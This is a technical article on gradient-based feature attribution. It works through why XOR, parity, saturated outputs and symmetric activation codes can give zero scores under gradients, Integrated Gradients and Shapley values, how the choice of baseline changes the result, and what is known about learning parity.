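# XOR, parity and symmetric feature codes: when gradient attribution returns zero, and what higher derivatives recover

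## What attribution by gradients measures

Feature attribution methods explain one output of a machine learning model by giving each feature a score for its contribution. A feature is usually an input variable, such as a pixel, a word or an entry in a medical record. It can also be a direction in a network's internal activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. In *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) consider a model that predicts a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease for one patient than for the standard patient, and ask which entries in that patient's profile account for the difference.

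Developers use such scores to debug models and select features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also give the example of a doctor judging how far to rely on a network's reading of a medical image. The most direct way to get a score is to remove a feature and run the model again, but this requires at least one run per feature, or 10,000 runs for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that gradients give the scores of all features at once, in one or a few forward and backward passes through the network, and that the same technique works for neurons or whole layers inside the model.

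### Gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients

A network maps an input x = (x1, …, xd) to an output f(x). The partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all d partial derivatives at x.

The gradient measures sensitivity, which is not quite contribution. In a linear model, f(x) = β1·x1 + … + βd·xd, the derivative for feature i is β_i whatever value the feature has, while its contribution also depends on how large x_i is. Gradient × input therefore multiplies the two:

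x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

People who use linear models have long inspected the product of each coefficient and its feature value. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the gradient as the natural counterpart of the coefficients in a deep network.

A contribution must also be measured against a reference input, called the baseline. For the linear model, Butler and colleagues write the attribution as β_i · (x_i − x'_i), where x' is the baseline. The idea comes from how people ordinarily talk about causes. When they blame an event on something, they have in mind what would have happened without it. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for image networks and a vector of zeros for text models. Gradient × input also has a baseline, the input in which every feature is zero, although its formula doesn't show it explicitly.

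Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, makes the baseline explicit and looks at the gradient all the way from there to the input:

φ_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α·(x − x')) dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x' + α·(x − x') moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral averages the partial derivative for feature i along this line, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the feature's change from baseline to input. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. All three scores are forms of first-order attribution, the class of methods that use only first derivatives of the output, whether at one point, along a path or averaged over many inputs.

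What Integrated Gradients gains from the path is completeness, the property that the scores add up to the change in the output:

φ_1 + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x')

Sarpong and Commey (2026) derive the equation in two steps in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Let g(α) be the output at the point x' + α(x − x') on the line. By the chain rule, the derivative of g is the sum over all features of ∂f/∂x_i times (x_i − x'_i). Integrating this derivative from α = 0 to α = 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x') on one side and the sum of the scores on the other. Gradient × input satisfies the equation for a linear f with f(0) = 0, but in general not for other functions.

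A one-variable network shows why the path matters. Sundararajan and colleagues require that when the input and baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, an attribution method must give that feature a nonzero score. The plain gradient breaks this rule. Their counterexample has baseline 0, input x = 2 and the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The output rises with slope 1 until x = 1, then stays at 1. So f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 1, and x is responsible for the whole change, yet the derivative at x = 2 is 0 and gradient × input is 2 · 0 = 0. On the path from 0 to 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is ½, so the Integrated Gradients score is 2 · ½ = 1, the full difference. The flatness at the input is called saturation, and it is one of several causes of a zero gradient.

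Completeness rules out a false zero for a feature only when that feature alone differs from the baseline. If several features differ and the output changes, completeness implies only that at least one of them has a nonzero score, as Sarpong and Commey point out. If the output is the same at the input and the baseline, completeness allows every score to be zero.

The split among the features also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey use f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), both derivatives equal α along the path, and each feature gets ½. From the baseline (1, 0), only the second feature changes, and the scores are 0 and 1. Both pairs add up to the correct total of 1, and the first feature's zero is correct for the second baseline, where x1 already has its input value.

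### What a first-order score leaves out

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by its derivatives there. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, expand the network around the baseline. To second order, the expansion reads:

f(x) ≈ f(x') + Σ_i ∂f/∂x_i · (x_i − x'_i) + ½ · Σ_i Σ_j ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j · (x_i − x'_i)·(x_j − x'_j)

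with all derivatives at x'. The first sum treats the network as if it were linear. The second contains the Hessian, the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives. Its diagonal entries, ∂²f/∂x_i², each concern a single feature and measure how the slope in that feature changes as the feature itself moves. The function f(a) = a² has slope 0 and second derivative 2 at a = 0: moving a by +1 or by −1 raises the output equally, and only the size of the move counts. The mixed entries, ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j with i different from j, concern pairs. They measure how the slope in one feature changes as another moves. Every pair occurs twice in the double sum, once in each order, so the factor ½ cancels for the mixed terms.

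Mixed derivatives reflect interaction, the part of several features' joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects. Butler and colleagues use the example f(x1, x2) = 3·x1·x2, where the derivative with respect to x1 is 3·x2, so the influence of x1 depends on x2. They stress that interaction is a property of the model and does not depend on correlation between the features in the data. For example, wind speed and temperature may be uncorrelated, and a model of bicycle rentals may still react more strongly to wind when it is cold. In an additive model, f(x) = f1(x1) + … + fd(xd), every mixed derivative is zero.

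An additive model and a model with interactions can have the same first-order scores. The product x1·x2 got the scores (½, ½) at the input (1, 1) from the zero baseline. The additive function ½·x1 + ½·x2 gets the same scores and has the same outputs at both points. Butler and colleagues make the general point that interaction cannot be detected from the attributions alone. For this reason they, and before them Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) in *Explaining Explanations*, extend Integrated Gradients to pairs of features.

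Deng and colleagues show that existing methods divide a joint effect differently. Their toy network recognises a study room using f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 if not. The term 3·book is an independent effect, and 2·desk·lamp·book is an interaction of three features. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a feature's effect over all sets of other features, gives each object a third of the interaction. Occlusion, which blanks out one feature at a time, gives each object the whole interaction and so counts it three times. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline where all three variables are 0, also gives each object a third of the interaction, which is ⅔ for the lamp.

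Gradient × input uses only the linear term, and the result depends on where the derivative is evaluated. Sarpong and Commey describe it as the first-order term of an expansion around the origin. Strictly, the derivative is evaluated at the input x, so the expansion is around x, and the product estimates the change in output between x and the origin. In the study room with all three objects present, the scores are 5 for the book, 2 for the desk and 2 for the lamp. They add up to 9, while the output is 5. In the empty room, the derivative is 3 for the book and 0 for the desk and the lamp. All second derivatives are also zero there, and the lowest-order nonzero derivative involving the desk or the lamp is the third-order one that involves all three objects.

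The amount a first-order score can miss has a known upper limit. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider every attribution method that satisfies completeness, gives zero to features the function ignores, and is linear in the function. They prove that the scores of such a method equal a first-order term plus a remainder. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and small changes in the function change the scores by a limited amount, the remainder's length is at most L·d·M/2. Here d is the number of features, L is a constant of the method at that input, and M is the Hessian's largest size anywhere on the input space. For a linear function, M is 0 and the first-order term gives the exact scores. A large M allows a large remainder but does not force one, so the theorem can establish that first-order scores are safe but not that they fail.

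### XOR and parity

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is a rule with two yes-or-no features that is true when exactly one of them is on. A staircase lamp with a switch on each floor works this way: flipping either switch always changes the light, and the position of one switch alone does not tell whether the lamp is on. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) writes the rule as x1·(1 − x2) + x2·(1 − x1), with 1 for on and 0 for off. Multiplied out, this is

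XOR = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2

Many derivations are simpler if on is +1 and off is −1. With s_i = 2·x_i − 1, the rule becomes a product of two features.

| x1 | x2 | XOR in 0/1 coding | s1 | s2 | s1·s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The product s1·s2 is −1 where XOR is true and +1 where it is false, and *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (2011) defines XOR by these values. If +1 stands for "true", XOR equals −s1·s2. Other authors, including O'Donnell and Tan in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), avoid the minus sign by coding "on" as −1. Because conventions differ, authors usually say that XOR equals s1·s2 up to sign.

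Parity extends XOR to k features and is true when an odd number of them are on. In ±1 coding it is the product s1·s2·…·sk, again up to sign. In 0/1 coding the number of terms grows quickly with k. For three features, parity is x1 + x2 + x3 − 2·(x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3) + 4·x1·x2·x3.

O'Donnell and Tan prove that every function of ±1 features is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of those features, with exactly one possible set of weights. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) restates the result as background for an analysis of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Even an ordinary rule like a majority vote among three features contains the parity of all three, s1·s2·s3, because the vote equals ½·s1 + ½·s2 + ½·s3 − ½·s1·s2·s3.

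Parity also shows that a feature can affect the output without being statistically related to it on its own. O'Donnell and Tan define a feature's influence as the fraction of inputs at which flipping it changes the output. Each voter in a majority vote of three has an influence of ½, while every feature in parity has an influence of 1, the maximum. Yet if each feature is on half the time, independently of the others, the output of parity is statistically independent of any single feature. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* notes this for XOR. It also reports that on XOR data, the built-in importance score of XGBoost, a popular library for decision-tree models, gave all the weight to one of the two features, although XOR is symmetric in the two.

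A truth table fixes a function's output only at the corners, where every feature is fully on or off. Derivatives also depend on the function's values between the corners. For example, (x1 − x2)² and x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 have the same truth table, but at the corner (1, 1) the gradient of the first is (0, 0) and the gradient of the second is (−1, −1). A trained network with this truth table may behave like either polynomial between the corners, or differently from both.

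The coding also changes what a zero baseline means. In 0/1 coding, the input (0, 0) is a corner with both features off, and x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 has gradient (1, 1) there. In ±1 coding, (0, 0) is the centre, halfway between on and off for both features. Both first derivatives of s1·s2 are 0 at the centre, while the mixed second derivative is 1. If we add a third feature that the function ignores, its derivative there is also 0, so all three features get a first-order score of zero even though two of them decide the output. A feature with a symmetric code, which shifts the activation by +v or −v equally often and matters only through the size of the shift, can also score zero. A further computation is therefore needed to tell an unused feature from one that the network uses only jointly with others or only symmetrically.

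## Building test cases whose gradient is zero

Testing whether a method can tell unused features from features the gradient misses requires functions whose dependence on each feature is known. The table lists four small functions, each with a zero gradient for a different reason. Their derivatives follow directly from the product and chain rules and are not findings from the literature.

| Cause | Function | Where the gradient is zero | Where it is not |
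|---|---|---|---|
| Partner absent | x1·x2 | for x1, at (1, 0) | for x1, at (1, 1): 1 |
| Symmetric code | (v·(h − μ))² | at h = μ | at h = μ ± v: ±2v |
| Saturation | tanh(5·s1·s2) | at every corner, nearly: ±0.0009 | for s1, at (0, 1): 5 |
| Cancellation by averaging | s1·s2 | on average over the corners | at each corner: ±1 |

Each function can also take an extra feature that it ignores, as a control. The function's derivative with respect to this feature is exactly zero everywhere.

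### Four causes of a zero gradient

The product x1·x2, with 0 for off and 1 for on, is a logical AND. Its derivative with respect to x1 is x2, so at the input (1, 0), where x2 is off, that derivative is 0. This zero correctly describes the effect of changing x1 alone, even by a large amount, because turning x1 off leaves the output at 0. The function still depends on x1, because when x2 is on, the derivative is 1 and x1 decides the output. At (0, 0), both derivatives are 0 and changing either feature alone has no effect, but turning on both raises the output to 1.

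*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general version of this function in an open-source collection of small networks for testing attribution methods. In this version, a continuous feature has one weight when a yes-or-no feature is 0 and another when it is 1. Its example is a credit model in which the importance of a client's salary depends on whether the client is young or old. The product x1·x2 is the special case with weights 0 and 1.

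For the symmetric code, let a layer's activation be the vector h = μ + s·v, where μ is the activation without the feature, v is a vector of length 1, and s is −1, 0 or +1. The feature is inactive at s = 0 and active at −1 and +1, which occur equally often. Suppose that a later layer computes

f(h) = (v·(h − μ))²

where v·(h − μ) is the inner product. This equals s, so the output is s², which is 1 when the feature is active and 0 when it is not. The gradient with respect to h is 2·(v·(h − μ))·v, or 2s·v. For μ = (1, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the active states are (1.6, 2.8) and (0.4, 1.2). Their gradients are (1.2, 1.6) and (−1.2, −1.6), and the gradient at μ is (0, 0).

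The average activation is also μ, no matter how often the feature is active, so the gradient there is zero. The average of the gradients over all inputs is also zero. Simple linear methods fail too, because the mean of the active states equals the inactive state. Subtracting one group's mean from the other's therefore gives the zero vector, and the correlation between v·h and the output is zero.

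XOR can produce a symmetric code. Suppose a network adds two features in ±1 coding along the same direction v, each with weight ½, so that s = (s1 + s2)/2. Then s is +1 or −1 if the two features agree and 0 if they differ, and s² = (1 + s1·s2)/2. Squaring keeps the size of s, which shows whether the features agree, and discards its sign, which shows only the value they share.

In the saturated case, the output has almost reached a limit of tanh, which rises from −1 to +1 and is nearly flat beyond about ±3. The derivative of tanh(5·s1·s2) with respect to s1 is 5·s2·(1 − tanh²(5·s1·s2)), with magnitude about 0.0009 at every corner. Yet flipping s1 at (1, 1) moves the output from 0.9999 to −0.9999. Linear extrapolation from the gradient predicts a change of −0.0018, about 1,100 times too small. The function is steep between the corners, with a slope of 5 at (0, 1). The corner derivative depends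 strongly on the factor inside tanh. With 1 instead of 5 it is 0.42, and with 10 it is less than one ten-millionth.

Image networks also saturate. In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) follow the score for an image's class along the straight line from a black image to the full one. In one example, the score climbs from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the line, then stays flat. They find that gradients from the flat part give much noisier pictures of what the network responded to, although they support this mainly with example images.

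One remedy is to differentiate the score before the last flattening step. Without tanh, the derivative of 5·s1·s2 is +5 or −5 at every corner. Sarpong and Commey likewise define a classifier's output as its score before the softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities. This remedy doesn't help if an earlier layer causes the flatness, and it can create the opposite error. Lee and colleagues include a model in which some features add the same amount to every class score. These features don't affect the prediction, because the probabilities depend only on differences between the scores, but each single score still has a nonzero derivative with respect to them.

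The average gradient can be zero even if every individual gradient is large. The gradient of s1·s2 is (s2, s1), so each derivative is +1 at two of the corners and −1 at the other two. If all four corners are equally likely, the average gradient is (0, 0), while the average absolute value is 1 for both features. The cancellation requires balanced inputs. If s2 is +1 in 90 per cent of the inputs, the average derivative with respect to s1 is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

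Partial cancellation also happens in ordinary functions. The polynomial for a majority vote of three features has a linear term with weight ½ for each feature and a further term that multiplies all three. Averaged over all corners, the derivative with respect to each feature is ½, the weight of its linear term, because the derivative of the product term averages to zero. For any function in this polynomial form, the gradient averaged uniformly over the corners contains only the weights of the linear terms.

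### Exact parity has a gradient at every corner

These examples show that whether a parity's gradient is zero depends on where it is evaluated, so the common shorthand that parity is "invisible to gradients" is inaccurate. For a parity of k features in ±1 coding, the derivative with respect to one feature is the product of the other k − 1 features. At a corner this product is +1 or −1, so the gradient has an entry of size 1 for every feature in the parity. Changing s1 from +1 to −1 changes the output by exactly −2 times the derivative with respect to s1. At the centre, the derivative is 0 for any parity of two or more features. Halfway between the centre and a corner, its size is (½)^(k−1), which is ½ for two features and about 0.002 for ten.

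These values are specific to the polynomial s1·s2·…·sk, and another function with the same truth table can have different ones. Let t be the number of features that are on, in 0/1 coding. Then cos(π·t) computes parity, because it is +1 for even t and −1 for odd t. Its derivative for each feature is −π·sin(π·t), which is 0 for every whole number t, so every labelled input is at a peak or trough of the cosine and has zero gradient. A network can contain such a function, since *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that a single neuron with a sinusoidal activation can represent parity.

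*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) constructs parity by hand with one layer of ReLUs. For each even number 2i, three ReLUs start to rise when the count t reaches 2i − ½, 2i and 2i + ½. Their sum, with weights 1, −2 and 1, is a tent of height ½ that peaks at 2i and is 0 at all other whole numbers. Multiplying the sum of the tents by 4 and subtracting 1 gives +1 for even counts and −1 for odd ones. The network is flat around every odd count, so its input gradient there is exactly zero. At an even count the slope jumps from +4 to −4, and the derivative that software returns depends on its convention for a ReLU at its kink.

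Whether a gradient detects parity therefore depends on how the network computes it, on the point of evaluation and on any averaging.

### Wiring a network by hand or training it

The function between the corners matters, so we need to know it for any test network. Lee and colleagues argue for setting the weights by hand. The rule that generates the data doesn't determine how a trained network computes its answers, because many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. If an attribution then disagrees with the rule, the attribution method may be wrong, or the network may have learned something else.

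When a network's weights are set by hand, errors in an attribution can only come from the attribution method. Lee and colleagues therefore pair each of their tabular data sets with a hand-wired network, and they supply trained versions for comparison. When they ran common attribution methods on the collection, they found a discrepancy in the implementation of a popular attribution library.

The collection can build a network for any formula made of AND, OR and NOT, including XOR, with features in ±1 coding. It supplies expected attribution scores for AND and OR, but for formulas in general it uses a numerical measure of how faithful the scores are to the network. Someone who builds an XOR network knows that the output depends on both features, and can check whether a method finds both. Deciding how large the two scores should be requires a further rule for dividing a joint effect.

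Hand-wiring a network shows that a gradient can be zero, but not that this happens in practice. Knowing which functions networks learn helps determine whether it does. Training also uses gradients, but those are derivatives of the error with respect to the weights, while attribution uses derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs or activations.

A model with one weight, w·s1·s2, shows the difference between the weight gradient and the input gradient. Suppose training minimises half the squared difference between the output and the target s1·s2. The derivative of this error with respect to w is w − 1 at every corner, and the derivative of the output with respect to s1 is w·s2. As training moves w from 0 to 1, the weight gradient goes from −1 to 0, while the input gradient goes from 0 to either +1 or −1. A weak training signal for parity is therefore not evidence that attribution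 fails on a network that has learned parity.

### Why parity of many features is hard to learn

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated the training problem in 2017 by training a network with one hidden layer of 10·d ReLUs to compute the parity of a random subset of d features. As d grew, the accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell, and at about d = 30 the network did no better than guessing within a reasonable time. The tent construction proves that a layer of this size can represent every such parity, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the failure.

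Their explanation starts from the number of possible targets. With d features there are 2^d subsets and so 2^d parities, any two of which are uncorrelated if the inputs are uniformly random. For given weights, the weight gradient depends on the target only through the target's correlation with certain functions determined by the network. No function can correlate strongly with many of the parities, because the squares of its correlations with all of them add up to at most the function's mean square.

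The part of the weight gradient that varies with the target has a squared length of at most G²/2^d, averaged over all targets, where G² is an upper limit on the mean squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. At d = 30, the denominator is about one billion, so the gradient is almost the same whichever parity the network is supposed to learn, and this holds for any architecture.

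The bound is strong evidence, but Abbe and Sandon (2020) stress in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that it does not rule out learning parity with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of updating weights on small random batches of data. They note that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients of the loss on a list of random inputs.

The difficulty is also much smaller when only a few features matter. Barak and colleagues trained networks on parities of two, three or four features among 10, 20 or 30. They tried 15 network configurations with many batch sizes, starting weights and error functions. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Thirty features have about a billion subsets, but only 27,405 of them contain exactly four features. When applied to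 these 27,405 targets alone, the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allows a target-dependent signal about 39,000 times larger in squared length.

In most of these runs, the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues show that the weights move steadily while the error is still flat, so the drop isn't a lucky hit after random search. Even at the start, the weight gradient averaged over all inputs can differ slightly between the relevant and the irrelevant features, and repeated updates amplify this difference. The proof for ReLU networks requires specially chosen starting weights and very large batches, so it covers fewer settings than the experiments.

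Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the random choice of the subset, and noted that a suitable recurrent network can learn the fixed parity of all d features. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove that a fixed parity can be hard to learn too, at least for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, random Gaussian starting weights and gradient descent with added noise. Such a network needs only k + 1 hidden units to represent a parity of k features exactly, but the weight gradients are typically exponentially small in k, so the noise dominates and training resembles a random walk.

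The theorem requires k to be at least 72 times a logarithm that grows with the network's width, the number of inputs and the number of training steps. If the noise and starting weights have variance 1 and the network has just enough units for the full parity, the minimum k is more than 1,000 features. The theorem therefore explains why the difficulty grows with k, but it does not cover the failures at 30 features, for which the evidence is still experimental.

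These results suggest that standard training on unstructured inputs is unlikely to produce a parity of dozens of features but can readily produce parities of two to four. Real data is rarely uniformly random, which can make larger parities easier to learn. Barak and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks learn parities efficiently from inputs with a favourable distribution. They leave open to what extent natural tasks, for example in language processing or program synthesis, contain parts that resemble parity.

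### Which interactions trained networks contain

A study from December 2025 measures interactions in networks trained on ordinary data. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, take a pair of features i and j and a set S of other features that are present as context. They write v(S) for the output when the network receives only the features in S, with the others typically replaced by their average values. The interaction of the pair in this context is

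Δv(i, j, S) = [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})] − [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the effect of adding i when j is present, and the second is its effect when j is absent. For the product x1·x2, with both features on and 0 as the replacement value, the first is 1 and the second is 0. Deng, Ren and colleagues then average the interaction over all contexts of the same size m, and call m the order of the interaction.

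They found the same U-shaped pattern across image classifiers, models of 3D shapes, language models such as BERT and networks for tabular data. Interactions were strong when fewer than about a tenth or more than nine tenths of the features were present, and weak when about half were. The pattern was already visible by the tenth pass through the training data. They argue that medium-sized contexts are far more numerous and that their training signals point in different directions and largely cancel, so the network learns medium-order interactions less well.

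Deng, Ren and colleagues derive a formula for this effect by assuming that the weight gradients of the interactions average to zero at each order. With n features, the training signal at order m is proportional to (n − m − 1)/√C(n − 2, m), where C(n − 2, m) is the number of contexts of size m. For n = 20, the expression is 19 at order 0, about 0.05 at order 9 and 1 at order 18, so the curve is U-shaped but much lower on the right than on the left. They report a close match with the measured curves, but they obtain it by replacing n with a much smaller effective number of features, so the measured pattern is better supported than the formula.

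The order of an interaction in this study is different from the number of features in a parity. For balanced ±1 features, if absent features are set to their average value of 0, the parity of all n features is 0 unless every feature is present, so its pair interactions appear only at the highest order, n − 2. The product of just two features has the same interaction at every order, including the medium ones. If absent features instead take their opposite value, the pair interactions of the full parity have size 4 at every order. Strong high-order interactions in a trained network are therefore consistent with a large parity but don't show that there is one.

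Deng, Ren and colleagues also divide the strength at each order by the average over all orders, so the curves show relative strengths and not how large interactions are compared with the effects of single features. Training choices also change the pattern. When the team added a loss term that suppressed high-order interactions in networks for tabular data, the networks fitted the training data less closely but reached similar accuracy on new data.

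The evidence suggests that some causes of a zero gradient are more common than others. For a gradient to be zero because a partner feature is absent, one feature only has to change the effect of another, and the study finds such pairs in every type of network it covers. Saturation requires no interaction between features. A feature's effects can cancel in an average whenever it raises the output in some contexts and lowers it in others. Large parities are probably rare, for the same reasons they are hard to learn.

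It is harder to estimate how often symmetric codes occur. Networks readily learn the XOR of two features, and they can compute it with a symmetric code by adding the two features along one direction and reading off the size of the sum. But they can also compute XOR without such a code, so the ease of learning it isn't evidence of how common symmetric codes are. An estimate would require measurements of the activations of trained networks, which neither the parity experiments nor the interaction study provides.

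## Running first-order methods on the test cases

For parity and the symmetric code, simple algebra gives the exact score that each first-order method assigns to every feature. The scores below are calculated directly unless a source is cited.

### Parity from the all-off baseline

In 0/1 coding, the parity of k features is

P(x) = ½ − ½·(1 − 2·x1)·(1 − 2·x2)·…·(1 − 2·xk)

Each factor is +1 when its feature is off and −1 when it is on, so P is 1 when an odd number of features are on and 0 otherwise. The derivative with respect to one feature is the product of the other k − 1 factors.

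Suppose that m of the k features are on and that Integrated Gradients starts from the input with all features off. At the fraction t of the way to the input, the m features have the value t and the others are still 0. The derivative for each of the m features is therefore (1 − 2t)^(m−1). Each of them moves from 0 to 1, so its score is

∫₀¹ (1 − 2t)^(m−1) dt = (1 − (−1)^m) / (2m)

which is 1/m for odd m and 0 for even m. When m is even, the derivative in the second half of the line mirrors the first half with the opposite sign, and the two halves cancel. A feature that is off doesn't move at all, so it scores 0 whatever m is.

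For XOR, the scores are (1, 0) at the input (1, 0) and (0, 0) at the input (1, 1). Janizek and colleagues report the same for a neural network that represents XOR. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) identical scores, even though both features of (1, 1) differ from the baseline and turning off either one would change the output.

The result doesn't depend on this polynomial. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients gives two features equal scores if swapping them never changes the function and their values agree in both the input and the baseline. If this holds for every pair of the m features, completeness fixes each score at (f(x) − f(x'))/m. Integrated Gradients therefore gives the same zeros for a network that computes parity with a cosine.

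A trained network may treat its features slightly differently between the corners, and then only the sum of the scores is certain. For example, adding 3·x1·(1 − x1)·x2 to the XOR polynomial leaves the truth table unchanged, because the extra term is 0 at every corner, but it changes the scores at (1, 1) from (0, 0) to (−½, +½).

The baseline Shapley method starts with every feature at its baseline value, switches the features to their input values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. A feature's score is the average change in output from switching it, taken over all possible orders. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, distinguish this version from several others that define a feature's absence differently.

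For parity from the all-off baseline, switching on any of the input's m active features flips the output, so the changes in any order are +1, −1, +1 and so on. Each feature is equally likely to have any position in the order, so its Shapley value, the average change, is 1/m for odd m and 0 for even m, as with Integrated Gradients. The same values follow from symmetry and completeness, which Shapley values satisfy.

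Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can differ if the features play different roles. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change in output to x1, because x1 is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are ½ each.

Baseline Shapley values are zero for even m because they add up effects of opposite sign, which cancel. Flat regions and step size cannot cause this zero, because the method uses no gradients and runs the network only at corners.

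Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) describe this cancellation for functions in general in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. They treat the output as a function of the set S of features that have their input values, while the rest have their baseline values. The function is even if replacing S with its complement never changes the output, and odd if doing so always reverses its sign. Every function is the sum of an even part and an odd part, and the Shapley values depend only on the odd part.

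The even part contributes nothing to the Shapley value because its changes come in opposite pairs. Take a feature i and a set S without it, and let R contain all the remaining features. For an even function, adding i to R changes the output by the same amount as adding i to S, but with the opposite sign. The Shapley formula gives both changes the same weight, so they cancel.

Fumagalli and colleagues also give a formula that applies directly to parity. They write the function as a weighted sum of parities in ±1 coding, with weight β_T for the parity of the features in the set T. The Shapley value of feature i is then −2 times the sum of β_T/|T| over all sets T that contain i and have an odd number of members. For P with m features on, the only nonconstant term is the parity of those m features, with weight −½. The formula therefore gives each of them 1/m if m is odd and 0 if m is even, because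 no odd-sized set contributes.

This affects functions that are far from pure parity. At the input (1, 1), the function 0.1·x1 + XOR(x1, x2) has Shapley values of 0.1 and 0, and Integrated Gradients gives the same scores. The second feature gets the same score as an unused one, although setting it to 0 would raise the output from 0.1 to 1.1.

More computation can't reveal x2 here, because its exact Shapley value is zero. Fumagalli and colleagues take advantage of this blind spot by leaving the even terms out of their estimator. With about 100 network runs per feature, their method had the best average rank of eleven estimators on eight prediction tasks.

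### Changing the baseline

In ±1 coding, a zero baseline is the centre, and parity is the product f(s) = s1·s2·…·sk. At the fraction t of the way from the centre to a corner, the derivative for feature i is t^(k−1) times the product of the other features. Multiplying by s_i and integrating gives

φ_i = f(s) · ∫₀¹ t^(k−1) dt = f(s)/k

Every feature in the parity now gets a score of size 1/k at every corner, and an unused feature gets 0. Baseline Shapley values are the same, because the product is 0 while any feature is still at 0. The last feature to change in each order therefore receives the whole output, and each feature is last in 1/k of the orders.

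The table compares the two baselines for a parity of four features. Both columns use the same output, P, which is ½ at the centre.

| Features on | Output | All-off baseline, per on feature | All-off baseline, per off feature | Centre baseline, per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | −⅛ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +⅛ |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −⅛ |
| 3 | 1 | ⅓ | 0 | +⅛ |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | – | −⅛ |

Recoding the features from 0/1 to ±1 doesn't change the Integrated Gradients score if the baseline stays at the same corner, because each feature's displacement doubles and its derivative halves. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property affine scale invariance and compare it to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The coding matters because people often leave the baseline at zero, which is a different point in each coding. Sarpong and Commey list a zero baseline as common in gradient implementations.

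Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the output at the baseline is close to zero. This check doesn't prevent the problem, because the all-off corner passes it when the output is P.

Even with the baseline at the centre, a relevant feature can score zero if its contributions from different terms of the function cancel. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, show that under a continuity condition, a gradient-based method's scores on monomials (products of powers of the features) determine its scores on any analytic function. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients divides a monomial's value among its features in proportion to their exponents. In f = s1 − 2·s1·s2 at (1, 1), s1 gets +1 from the first term and −1 from its half of the second. Its total score is 0, but flipping s1 to −1 changes the output from −1 to +1.

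The centre may also be absent from the training data, in which case the network's output there can be anything. A network that computes XOR as cos(π·(x1 + x2)) outputs −1 at the centre (½, ½). On the line from there to (1, 0), x1 + x2 stays at 1, so the output stays at −1 and both features score 0. For this network, the centre baseline gives nonzero scores at (0, 0) and (1, 1), but scores both features 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), although the output depends on both.

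Using many baselines avoids this difficulty. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a version of the Shapley value that draws the baseline at random and averages the scores. For s1·s2 with all four corners equally likely as baselines, s1 gets a score of 2f from the corner that differs from the input only in s1, and 0 from each of the other three. The average is f/2, the same as from the centre. Because this method runs the network only at corners, the answer is also correct for the cosine network.

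The repair needs balanced baselines, because the averaged scores add up to the output at the input minus the mean output over the baselines. For an input with output +1, the total is 1 if the baselines are split evenly between outputs of +1 and −1, but only 0.2 if 90 per cent of them have output +1 and the rest −1.

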